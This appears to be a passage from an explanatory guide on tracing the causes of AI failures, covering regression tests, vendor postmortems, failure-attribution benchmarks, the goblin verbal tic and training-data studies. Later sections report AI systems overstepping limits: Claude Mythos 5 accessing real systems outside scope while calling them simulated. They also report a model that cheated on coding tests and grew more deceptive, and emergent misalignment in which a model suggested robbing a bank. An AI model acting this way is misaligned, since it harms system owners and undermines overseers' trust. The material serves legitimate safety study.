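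A forced move also may not remove an old fault, because the successor can inherit it. OpenAI says it fine-tunes its models on ideal responses written by humans or by existing models. If the people selecting an existing model's answers miss a bad habit, some of the selected answers will contain it, and the next model will learn to reproduce it. Reusing a faulty reward signal can also produce the same behaviour in a model with entirely new weights. OpenAI's description doesn't show how common such inheritance is, but faults do return. Its models' odd habit of mentioning goblins, for example, came back in GPT-5.5. The shop should therefore save the conversations that went wrong and replay them on the successor while the old model is still available for comparison.

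## How are causes found in the software around the model?

The conversations that the shop saved can also help it find a cause in its own prompts, documents, tools and settings.

### From a complaint to a confirmed cause

The shop should save the full context of each failure before it repairs anything, because a repair can destroy the evidence. This context covers everything that reached the model, including the complete text the harness put together, the documents the search returned and the tools' responses, along with the model version, the settings and the times. Nobody could tell from only the customer's question and the chatbot's answer whether the model had received last year's policy page.

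The next step is to reproduce the failure and measure how often it occurs. Suppose the shop has 40 saved conversations in which the chatbot wrongly answered "60 days". The shop reruns each one 25 times in a copy of the system, and 610 of the 1,000 answers give the wrong limit. The failure doesn't recur every time because some of the original errors depended on an unlikely random choice.

The shop then lists what changed before the failure rate rose. It had edited the chatbot's greeting, switched to a newer model version, and raised the number of documents the search returns from three to five. It undoes each change separately in the copy and repeats the 1,000 runs each time.

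| Copy of the system | Wrong answers in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Same as the live product | 610 |
| Old greeting | 604 |
| Previous model version | 588 |
| Search returns three documents | 12 |
| Search returns five documents again | 617 |
| Search returns five documents, old policy page deleted | 9 |

Restoring the suspected cause, as in the fifth row, is an important check because undoing a change often means restarting the software. The restart can clear out old stored data, which might explain the improvement. If the failure returns when the shop restores the setting, the restart is a much less likely explanation.

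The last row shows that the new search setting was only the trigger. The old page was already in the index, but it ranked fourth or fifth, so the model never received it while the search returned only three documents. Going back to three documents would have stopped the errors but left the old page in the index. A list of recent changes therefore often leads to a trigger, and the team still has to look for the older fault that the trigger exposed.

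When the list of changes is long, the team can undo half of them, see whether the failure stops, and repeat the process on the half that contains the cause. Each round halves the list, so finding one cause among 32 changes takes five rounds. The method can fail when two changes cause the failure only together, because a split may separate them.

### The records an investigation needs

Ezell and colleagues propose sorting the possible causes of an agent's failure into three classes. System factors, such as training data, the system prompt and the harness code, stay the same from one use to the next. Contextual factors belong to the particular case, such as an unclear request, an unavailable tool or a misleading web page. Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. Ezell and colleagues use this last class to describe behaviour, without assuming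 that agents think like people.

Each class needs different records, as this simplified version of their scheme shows.

| Record | What it helps to reveal | Example at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt, logs of each harness component, change log | System factors | The search setting changed on Monday |
| Customer's request, retrieved documents, tool errors and tool state | Contextual factors | The search returned last year's page |
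| The model's written reasoning, answers and actions | All three classes | The model cited the old page and overlooked its date |
| Exact versions, temperature and random seeds | Mainly useful for rerunning the case | The copy uses the same model version |

Developers can easily forget to log the state of an agent's tools. For example, a log may show that the agent placed an order but not what was already in the shopping basket. Ezell and colleagues therefore recommend recording each tool's state before, during and after the agent uses it.

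Companies also delete records. According to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default in 2025, and both Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to store nothing for some approved customers. Deletion protects privacy, but it can prevent an investigation. For example, a customer who reads "60 days" and tries to return the shoes on day 45 would complain after a 30-day log had expired. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer for riskier uses, such as financial decisions, and extending the period when a case needs investigation.

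### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traced the complaints to three changes in the product.

| Change | Period | Models affected | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Claude Code seemed less intelligent |
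| Faulty deletion of earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tools |
| Instruction to write less | 16 April to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Worse code |

Together the three changes looked like a general decline in the model, because each affected different users at different times. The lower default effort level did not affect people who had chosen their own, and the deletion fault affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour. These two problems overlapped for two weeks. Between 10 and 16 April none of the three changes was active in the updated product, and then the new instruction made the code worse again. Anthropic says it was hard at first to tell the complaints apart from the usual variation in user feedback.

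Anthropic quickly confirmed that its API, the service through which other companies' software uses the models, was unaffected, which suggested that the fault was in the software around the model. A deployer can make a similar comparison by sending the same complete input directly to the model, bypassing the harness. If the answers are still bad, the fault is in that input, the model or the servers. If they improve, the harness is probably affecting the exchange in some way other than through the input.

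Anthropic lowered the default effort setting because, at high effort, the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. The company's tests had shown slightly worse results at medium effort but much shorter waits, and it judged the trade-off worthwhile. Users disagreed, but most never changed the default, even after Anthropic made the setting easier to find.

The deletion fault was a programming error. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so the model can see why it made each edit. Anthropic wanted to clear old reasoning once when a user returned after an hour, to make resuming cheaper. Instead, the program cleared it on every later turn of that session, so the model had less and less record of its reasons. Anthropic believes the same error made users reach their usage limits sooner, because the servers had to reprocess text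 they would otherwise have stored.

This fault got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and Anthropic's own daily use of the product. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, so a test that sent the same messages without a pause would never have triggered it. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to reproduce. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers, and the other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which hid the fault in most sessions. Finding and confirming the cause took over a week. When Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code, along with the related code they needed, Opus 4.7 found the error and Opus 4.6 did not.

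The brevity instruction limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in most final answers. Anthropic had tested it for several weeks and seen no drop in performance. During the investigation, the company removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. On one test, both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored 3% lower with the instruction, so Anthropic removed it.

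The post doesn't give the size of that test or say whether 3% means percentage points. If it does, a team would need about 4,200 tasks per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 60% to 57% when the versions attempt different tasks, and fewer when they attempt the same ones. Running many tests also produces false alarms. If 20 independent tests each have a 5% chance of showing a drop that isn't real, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Finding the same drop in two models makes chance a less likely explanation, and deleting a line about length does little harm if the finding is wrong.

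Anthropic says more of its staff will now use exactly the same version of Claude Code as the public. It will also run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to the system prompt, and gradually release any change that could make the model less capable.

### Three infrastructure bugs in 2025

Seven months earlier, Anthropic had investigated similar complaints and found the causes in its serving infrastructure. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a routing error, a faulty server configuration and a bug in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the hardware.

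The routing error began on 5 August 2025 and sent some short requests to servers meant for very long inputs. At first it affected 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the error more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. About 30% of people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

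These percentages describe the same error with different denominators. At a constant rate of 0.8%, a user who sends 50 independent requests has about a 33% chance (1 − 0.992^50) of at least one being misrouted. But the requests weren't independent, because the system tended to send a user's later messages to the same server. Some users therefore got repeated bad answers while others noticed nothing. The share of requests misrouted peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

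From 25 August, the faulty configuration occasionally made the model insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers or make obvious errors in code. Such symptoms are easy to test for once someone has seen them, and Anthropic added a check for unexpected characters.

The compiler bug's history began in December 2024, when Anthropic noticed that its software sometimes dropped the most probable next piece of text. It added a workaround. In August 2025, engineers traced the problem to parts of the calculation that rounded numbers differently. They corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a separate bug in a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable candidates. Without it, that method sometimes returned completely wrong results.

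The bug appeared or disappeared depending on which calculations ran before or after it and whether the engineers had their debugging tools switched on. The same input could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic eventually replaced the approximate method with an exact one. It never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4, so it is unclear whether that model was ever affected, but it sensibly reversed the change there too as a precaution.

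Anthropic says its standard tests missed these problems partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Its privacy rules also limited when engineers could read conversations that users had not reported, so the engineers often lacked the examples they needed. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the incident log on its status page, shows that the company had identified the causes by 12 September, 38 days after the routing error began.

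None of the six causes in the two postmortems was in a model's weights, although users reasonably suspected the model. The company responsible wrote both postmortems, and outsiders can't check most of the details.

### Automated failure attribution

An agent's run can contain over a hundred steps, so reading its log by hand is slow. Automated failure attribution uses a model to search the log of a failed run for the step that went wrong. Most of the research concerns multi-agent systems, in which several agents share a task. For example, one may plan, another browse the web and a third write code.

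*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a definition of the step responsible for a failure and a benchmark called Who&When. An agent's mistake at a given step is a "decisive error" if correcting it, with all earlier steps unchanged and later steps allowed to adjust, would turn the failed run into a success. If several mistakes pass this test, the benchmark counts the earliest.

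The benchmark contains 184 failed runs. Of these, 126 come from agent teams assembled by an algorithm and have at most 10 steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system, and some have as many as 130 steps. Three experts labelled the responsible agent and step in each run, which took 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per run. They were unsure about 15–30% of their first labels. The experts judged from the logs what a correction would have done, and nobody tested those judgments by making the corrections and rerunning the tasks.

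Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of asking GPT-4o which agent and which step caused a failure. Giving it the whole log at once worked best for finding the agent, with an accuracy of 53.5%. Showing it one step at a time until it reported a mistake worked best for finding the step, with an accuracy of 14.2%, compared with about 11.6% for random guessing. All three figures are averages over the two parts of the benchmark. In the longest logs, step accuracy fell almost to zero.

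Accuracy has risen a lot since then. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes EMFA, a method that maps which steps used information from which earlier steps, traces the wrong answer backward, and selects up to four suspect steps. It also looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. A model then judges whether correcting each suspect step would have made the run succeed. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave the task to newer models with a plain prompt.

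| Method | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o, whole log (2025) | 51.1% | 13.5% | 53.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o, step by step (2025) | 26.0% | 15.3% | 32.8% | 8.8% |
| EMFA with GPT-4o (2026) | 66.7% | 50.0% | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (2026) | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
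| Claude Opus 4.8 (2026) | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 (2026) | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |

The "short logs" come from the algorithm-assembled teams and the "long logs" from Magentic-One. The GPT-4o and EMFA rows are for tests in which the model wasn't given the correct answer to the task. EMFA found the right step in about 45% of all 184 runs.

The last three rows aren't directly comparable with the others. Their percentages are consistent with a test on 63 short and 28 long logs, about half the benchmark. With 28 logs, a score of 39.3% means 11 correct answers, and the true accuracy could plausibly be between 24% and 58%. These figures therefore can't establish which 2026 method is best, but they suggest that a newer model with a simple prompt can roughly match a specialised method running on GPT-4o.

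### What fuller records add

The logs in the Who&When benchmark contain what each agent wrote but not everything it read. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that developers can't reliably identify the cause from the logs in at least 21% of the benchmark's cases. Some of its labels may therefore be wrong, which would make even a perfect method look inaccurate.

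Chen and colleagues built another benchmark, TraceElephant, from 220 failures in three systems. It records how each system was set up and each agent's full input, including its instructions, the earlier messages it could see and the tools' responses. They then removed parts of the records to see how much each part helped.

| Records available | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Full records | 66% | 30% |
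| Without system information | 57% | 23% |
| Without agents' inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

With full records, accuracy at identifying the faulty step rose by about three quarters. If one agent in a team writes "60 days", it may have misread the current policy or correctly repeated an old one. Investigators need to see its input to tell which happened.

Chen and colleagues also let the method rerun the system from a suspected step to test what would have happened if that step had gone differently. Step accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.3%, about 7 more cases out of 220, though part of the gain could be due to chance. The reruns were fairly simple, and a longer series of tests might achieve more.

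The tool was also least accurate in the early steps, where Magentic-One's failures were concentrated, often in planning. Accuracy was 8% for failures in the first third of a run and 52% for those in the last third. A bad plan may cause no visible trouble until much later, while a failed download produces an error message immediately.

### Using the results as a list of suspects

If a method identifies the right step in 30–50% of cases, a team that rewrote whichever agent it identified would often change a part that worked. It makes more sense to treat the output as a list of possible causes and test each one.

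Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how useful such a list can be by testing *StepFinder*, a small model trained to score every step in a log. On the long logs in Who&When, its top choice was right in 23% of cases, and the correct step was among its top three in 30–35%, depending on the settings. On the short logs, the figures were 30% and 60–65%.

Zhu and colleagues found that one random guess is right in about 15% of short logs and 5% of long ones. Three different random guesses would therefore find the step in about 45% and 14%, which makes the result for short logs less impressive than it looks. The list helps more with long logs, where it does more than twice as well as chance and saves more reading.

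Misdiagnosing individual runs matters less when a team combines many cases. In the original Who&When experiments, GPT-4o correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one that caused the most failures in Magentic-One, with all three prompting methods. A developer could reasonably examine that agent first, even without trusting the diagnosis of any single run.

To test whether a step caused the failure, the team reruns the system from that step, with and without a correction. It needs both because an agent may succeed on a second attempt by luck. If 8 of 20 reruns succeed without the correction and 19 of 20 succeed with it, the correction clearly helps. A single successful rerun with the correction would have been weak evidence, since 40% of the uncorrected reruns succeeded too.

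Confirming the step where a run went wrong only partly explains the failure. If a search agent opened last year's page at step 2, that page will still be there for the next customer. To find out why the agent opened it, the team has to change the index, the agent's instructions and its search settings one at a time.

### When several corrections would each rescue the run

More fundamentally, a failed run may not have one decisive error, because correcting any of several steps might rescue it. For example, the shop might use a team of agents in which a search agent opens last year's policy at step 2, a writing agent overlooks the date and answers "60 days" at step 4, and a checking agent approves the answer at step 5. Correcting any of these steps would give the customer the right limit.

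The rule in Who&When puts the decisive error at step 2 because that error is the earliest. Chen and colleagues would choose step 5 because they look for the point at which failure becomes inevitable, and they count an earlier mistake as recoverable if a later agent is responsible for catching it. A tool that always chose step 5 would score 100% on this case under their definition and 0% under the Who&When rule.

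*DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a rule for runs in which no single correction is enough. If one agent gets the return limit wrong and another gets the postage wrong, correcting only one still leaves a wrong answer. The rule then selects the mistake whose correction brings the result closest to the right answer, so the choice depends on the measure of closeness.

People also disagree when they use the same definition. In TraceElephant, the experts' first independent labels had an agreement score of 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. They settled the uncertain cases by discussion. Some errors counted against a tool may therefore be reasonable differences of opinion.

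The definition matters for comparing tools and deciding whom to blame, but much less for repairs. The shop can test a correction at each of the three steps. It may find that deleting the old page prevents this error, while a better checking agent catches both this error and mistakes about delivery charges.

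## How are causes found in training and inside the model?

If the shop corrects its documents, prompt and settings and the chatbot still gives the wrong limit, the cause may be how the developer trained the model. The developer can't read the cause from the weights, so it has to examine saved copies of the model from different stages of training, the scores and examples used to train it, and the numbers the model computes while writing an answer. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes such an investigation into a harmless but persistent failure.

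### How OpenAI traced the goblins

From GPT-5.1 onward, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures increasingly often in their metaphors. No test score fell, and a single "little goblin" in an answer could be charming. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurrent expression that has little to do with what the conversation needs, and points out that identifying one takes repeated observations in comparable contexts.

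OpenAI first counted uses of "goblin" in November 2025, after users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. A safety researcher had seen the word a few times and asked colleagues to include it in their check. Its use in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" had risen by 52%. The company did not find this especially alarming at the time.

The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at which users were seeing the goblin mentions. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the system prompt for one of them, "Nerdy", asked for a playful, enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all goblin mentions. Its rate of mentions per response was about 78 times the rate for all other responses: (66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5). If the models had picked up an internet fashion, the mentions should have been spread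 more evenly.

The Nerdy prompt explained some of the playfulness, but mentions had also grown from one model version to the next. OpenAI therefore suspected the training that taught its models to follow personality instructions. That training used reinforcement learning, in which reward signals score the model's own answers. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to score answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets audited.

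A neutral reward would favour the creature answers in about half the datasets, rather than 76.2%. OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets there were, but the smallest number that gives 76.2% is 21 (16 of 21). With 21 independent datasets, a neutral reward would favour the creature answers in 16 or more only about 1% of the time. The audit can't show that the word itself raised the score, since answers with goblins may also be more playful in other ways. Training would make goblins more common in either case, but an auditor could test the word's effect by replacing only "goblin" in an answer and scoring it again.

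The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet the model also mentioned goblins without it. OpenAI tracked how often goblins appeared with and without the prompt during training and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For instance, if the rate with the prompt tripled from 1% to 3%, the rate without it might have gone from 0.02% to 0.06%. The habit could also spread because OpenAI reuses its models' answers as training examples. A search of the examples used to fine-tune GPT-5.5 found many containing "goblin" or "gremlin". Further checks added raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons to the list of suspect creatures, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

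### The repairs, and a model that started too early

Goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. Retiring it could remove only about two thirds of the mentions, because the rest came from responses without that personality. It also didn't change the model's weights.

For future models, OpenAI also removed the reward signal that favoured creatures and filtered training data that contained creature words.

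GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Employees noticed this as soon as they tested the model in Codex, so OpenAI added a line to Codex's system prompt. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the line forbids mentioning goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query." The line only suppresses the symptom, and OpenAI treated it that way. It also published a command that starts Codex without the line, for users who want the goblin references back.

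To find out whether the repairs in training worked, OpenAI would have to count mentions of goblins in the output of a model trained entirely after those repairs. It does not seem to have published such a count. The April post covers models only up to GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers a model released in September, has chapters on safety, health, hallucinations and alignment, but none has a heading on word habits.

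Outside tests don't settle the question either. In the blog post *goblin mode 24 hours later*, five models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 were each asked ten times what they would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure. Without a system prompt, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 mentioned goblins once each, and the other three never did. Ten answers without a goblin are compatible with a true rate of up to 26%. OpenAI had also at least begun training all five models before the repairs.

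### Telling a cause from a plausible story

OpenAI's account fits everything it reports, but a wrong account can also fit the known facts, especially if it was written after they were known. An explanation deserves more trust if it predicts failures that nobody has looked for yet, and if removing the supposed cause lowers the failure rate. Barez proposes a similar standard for research on the inner workings of models in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*. Explanations should enable experts to spot errors, and corrections based on them should fix the problem. The paper is a research agenda without results, and Barez notes in it that current methods rarely connect understanding to action.

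The goblin account meets part of this standard. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more often, even without the Nerdy prompt. This suggests that the prompt was not the whole cause, and it is consistent with the habit having spread through training. However, OpenAI does not report an ablation, in which it would train two copies of a model, one with the Nerdy reward and one without, and count the goblin mentions in each.

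Researchers outside OpenAI have run controlled tests of how such habits spread. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained small open models to mention goblins under one system prompt, then counted how often they did so under other prompts. They trained 120 models in all, covering four habits (mentioning goblins, flattery, short reasoning and cheating on coding tests), 15 training prompts and two base models. The goblin habit spread widely to other prompts when models learned it under "You are a helpful assistant", but mostly stayed with the training prompt when they learned it under some more unusual ones.

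Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model has a default character that influences its behaviour under every prompt. Training under a prompt that evokes a similar character changes the default, so a habit learned this way appears under every prompt. To test this, they measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal state from its default before training. The larger the distance, the more the habit later stayed limited to that prompt. The correlation was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B, so distance accounts for roughly half of the variation in the first model and a third in the second.

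They also changed the distance to see whether the spread changed with it. They trained a model so that its answers under a "playful" prompt matched its default answers on ordinary web text, then taught it a habit under that prompt. The gap between the goblin rate under the playful prompt and the average rate under other prompts shrank from 61.9 to 51.3 percentage points. For cheating on coding tests, the gap shrank from 18.5 points to about zero. Matching the playful prompt to other characters instead of the default had less effect. Closeness to the default seems to be a cause of spreading, though a fairly weak one for goblins.

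In that experiment, a model trained to mention goblins under a playful prompt mentioned them mostly under that prompt. This is consistent with ChatGPT, where goblin mentions were far more common under the Nerdy prompt and only a small part of the habit spread beyond it.

### What each method can show

The goblin investigation used two of the four main methods for finding causes in training. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at a particular stage of training.

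| Method | What investigators do | What the result can show |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing checkpoints | Run the same test on copies from different stages | When the behaviour appeared or grew |
| Auditing reward signals | Compare the scores of answers with and without the behaviour | Whether training favoured the behaviour |
| Attributing behaviour to training data | Rank training examples by how strongly they push the model toward the behaviour | Which examples to remove in a test |
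| Testing internal features | Find activity inside the model that changed with the behaviour, then strengthen or weaken it | Whether that activity can produce or prevent the behaviour |

The first three methods identify possible causes. To confirm one, the developer has to change the training and measure the behaviour again. *Concept Influence* (2026), for example, checks a ranking of training examples by removing the most influential ones, retraining the model and repeating the test. Retraining takes much more computation than rerunning a chatbot with one page deleted, so many investigations stop before this step.

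### Tracing a failure to training examples

Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, traced a previously unknown failure to a cause and tested that cause. They studied OLMo 2, an open model from AllenAI, which also publishes the model's training data and checkpoints. In a late stage of training, the model learned from 378,341 pairs of accepted and rejected answers to the same prompt. This training pushes the model toward the accepted answer in each pair.

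Xiao and Aranguri's method compares directions in the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it produces when it processes text. They took a prompt that the checkpoints before and after this stage answered differently, fed both answers to the earlier checkpoint, and subtracted one answer's average activations from the other's. The result is a direction that represents the change in behaviour. They did the same with the accepted and rejected answers in each training pair to find the direction in which that pair pushes the model. If the two directions are similar, the pair may have contributed to the change.

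They compared a random sample of real user prompts with a random sample of training pairs, rather than starting from a known fault. They then grouped the ones with similar directions and read the groups. One group showed that the model had learned to put headings in bold, and another showed that it had learned to give longer replies to "Hi". A third contained harmful requests that the earlier checkpoint refused and the later one answered.

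In the third group, the later model was more likely to comply with a harmful request if the user added a harmless formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit. Ordinary safety tests could easily miss this because they usually present harmful requests without such instructions. In many of the highest-ranked training pairs, a harmful answer was marked as accepted and a refusal as rejected, which offers an explanation for the behaviour. Nobody had planted these pairs; twenty language models had written the answers, and another model had graded them.

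To test this explanation, Xiao and Aranguri changed the data and retrained the model from the earlier checkpoint. They measured harmful answers on 120 prompts that included formatting instructions, using 100 answers per prompt.

| Change to the training pairs | Harmful answers | Score on a maths test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.63% | 72.5% |
| Remove 30,000 random pairs | 6.67% | 72.0% |
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 2.86% | 72.9% |
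| Swap accepted and rejected in 30,000 random pairs | 4.96% | 68.5% |
| Swap them in the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 1.66% | 68.2% |
| Remove the pairs from four suspect source models | 1.17% | 74.2% |

The comparison with random pairs makes the evidence strong. Removing the suspect pairs cut the harmful rate by 63%, while removing as many random pairs changed it little. Swapping the suspect pairs lowered the rate further, but swapping random pairs also lowered it, so part of that gain didn't depend on finding the right ones. Swapping also lowered the maths test score by about four points. Removing 12,000 random pairs gave a rate of 8.18%, so retraining alone may shift the result by about a percentage point, which is much less than the effects of the targeted removals.

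The explanation also held for new cases. Xiao and Aranguri built their ranking from 150 prompts written by a language model, but tested the retrained models on requests from real users. When they added the suspect direction to the earlier checkpoint's activations, harmful compliance rose from 0% to 29% on requests with formatting instructions and barely changed on requests without them.

Ranking all the pairs cost about $30 in computing time, not counting retraining. When the researchers removed only 3,000 pairs, using a language model to rank them by toxicity worked better than this method, with 3.48% harmful answers compared with 5.13%. They studied one failure in one model family, and they say no other recent, competitive open model comes with the data and checkpoints needed for such a test.

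### Changing features inside the model

A developer can also look for the cause in the model's activations and test it there without retraining. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues did this at OpenAI in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They studied GPT-4o, which can become malicious on unrelated subjects after further training on a narrow set of bad answers, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. One version, trained on wrong advice about car maintenance, suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money.

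The team used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features correspond to something people can recognise, such as a topic or a tone. The investigation had four steps:

1. Run the model on 44 test questions before and after the bad training, and measure how much the activity of each of 2.1 million features changed.
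2. Select the 1,000 features whose activity rose most.
3. Strengthen each one artificially in the original model and see whether it becomes malicious, then weaken the most effective ones in the misaligned models and see whether they recover.
4. Read the texts that activate the features that pass, to find out what they represent.

Of the ten features that stood out, the strongest responded to speech by morally questionable characters, and the team named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the ordinary GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it suppressed such answers in the misaligned versions. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text. In their view, training on bad advice makes the model more likely to imitate characters who would give such advice, including their other behaviour.

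This explanation predicted problems that the tests had not yet detected. The toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still 0%. The score began to rise when 25% of the health advice examples or 75% of the code examples were bad. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. That model scored 0% on the main misalignment test but was more deceptive in other tests.

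The team admits this was an easy case. The failure was already known and easy to provoke, and the extra training was short, so few other things had changed inside the model.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the approach on four open models. Training on subtly harmful advice made 17% to 35% of the models' answers misaligned. The researchers then chose about 30 features per model that looked relevant, and about a fifth of them produced misalignment when strengthened. The strongest feature, in Gemma 3 27B, produced misalignment in 62% of answers.

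Strengthening any feature disturbs a model, so the researchers also tried 50 random features in each of three models. On average, these produced misalignment in at most 0.2% of answers, compared with 2% to 5% for the chosen features, which suggests that the chosen features had a specific effect. But the features whose activity rose most in training did not have the strongest effect, and weakening some of the features that were good at producing misalignment did not suppress it. A feature that can produce a failure therefore may not have caused the failure being investigated. In the same way, the shop could make its chatbot answer "60 days" by adding any page with that figure, but this wouldn't show which page the chatbot had used last week.

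Vetter and colleagues then looked for the origin of the features. They searched a million web documents, a stand-in for the models' undisclosed training data, for the texts that activated the features most, and found stories about villains, domination and harmful power. Models trained on these documents did not reliably become misaligned. Models did become misaligned when trained on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material. So the effect depends on the form of the text, or on whether a model wrote it, as well as on the subject. The experiment doesn't rule out that such stories have an effect in the original training, which is much longer.

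### Why Claude Mythos 5 reasoned in a biased way

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which kept describing the real internet as a simulation.

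In July, Anthropic regarded the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models seemed to believe their targets were part of the exercise. That explanation was plausible but failed when Anthropic tested it. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims based on what the models wrote about their beliefs.

The company showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the incident one piece at a time, and the copies classified 79% of the pieces as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's output clearly identified the system as real in only 1% of its steps. The model could recognise these signs, but what came earlier in the session influenced how it interpreted them.

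Anthropic also edited the record of the incident and reran the model from the same point. When given stronger evidence at one decision point that the target was real, the model acknowledged that it might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%. It still went ahead in about 45% of runs, with or without the evidence. A plain statement that the system was on the public internet stopped it from going ahead every time. A reminder of which systems were in scope made the model stop at once in 90% of runs if it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40% if it came three steps earlier. Anthropic suspects that the model's own recent actions made it more likely to continue.

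These tests, like ablations of a prompt, identify conditions that mattered in the session, but they don't explain why training produced a model that reasons this way. To investigate this, Anthropic wrote 12 simulated scenarios that tempt a model to explain away a rule or a warning. It ran each scenario five times per model, and another model graded the reasoning from 1 (best) to 10.

| Model | Average score for biased reasoning (approximate) |
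|---|---|
| Older models, from Claude 4 to Opus 4.8 | 4.5–5.9 |
| Mythos Preview | 2.4 |
| Mythos 5 | 4.0 |
| Opus 5 | 1.7 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1.6 |

The scores have fallen over time, although Mythos 5 was worse than Mythos Preview. Models with less biased reasoning did not always take fewer harmful actions. In a simulated exercise similar to the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. The older Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did so in 21% and 22%. Anthropic warns that these rates depend on an automated tester that tries to provoke bad behaviour.

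Anthropic then looked for a cause in training. Mild forms of biased reasoning appeared in roughly 2% to 4% of training episodes, and the rate did not rise during training. In Mythos 5 it fell from 3.4% to 2.0%. Anthropic takes this as a sign that training did not directly reward the behaviour. That is reasonable but not conclusive, because some tasks may have rewarded it while others discouraged it.

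A narrower search found episodes in which the model excused reckless or dishonest acts because the website it was using was simulated. These episodes made up about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training and were concentrated in faulty computer tasks whose intended solution was unavailable. The websites in these tasks really were simulated, so training may have taught the model to assume a simulation whenever it was unsure. This is a hypothesis, and the behaviour became rarer during training.

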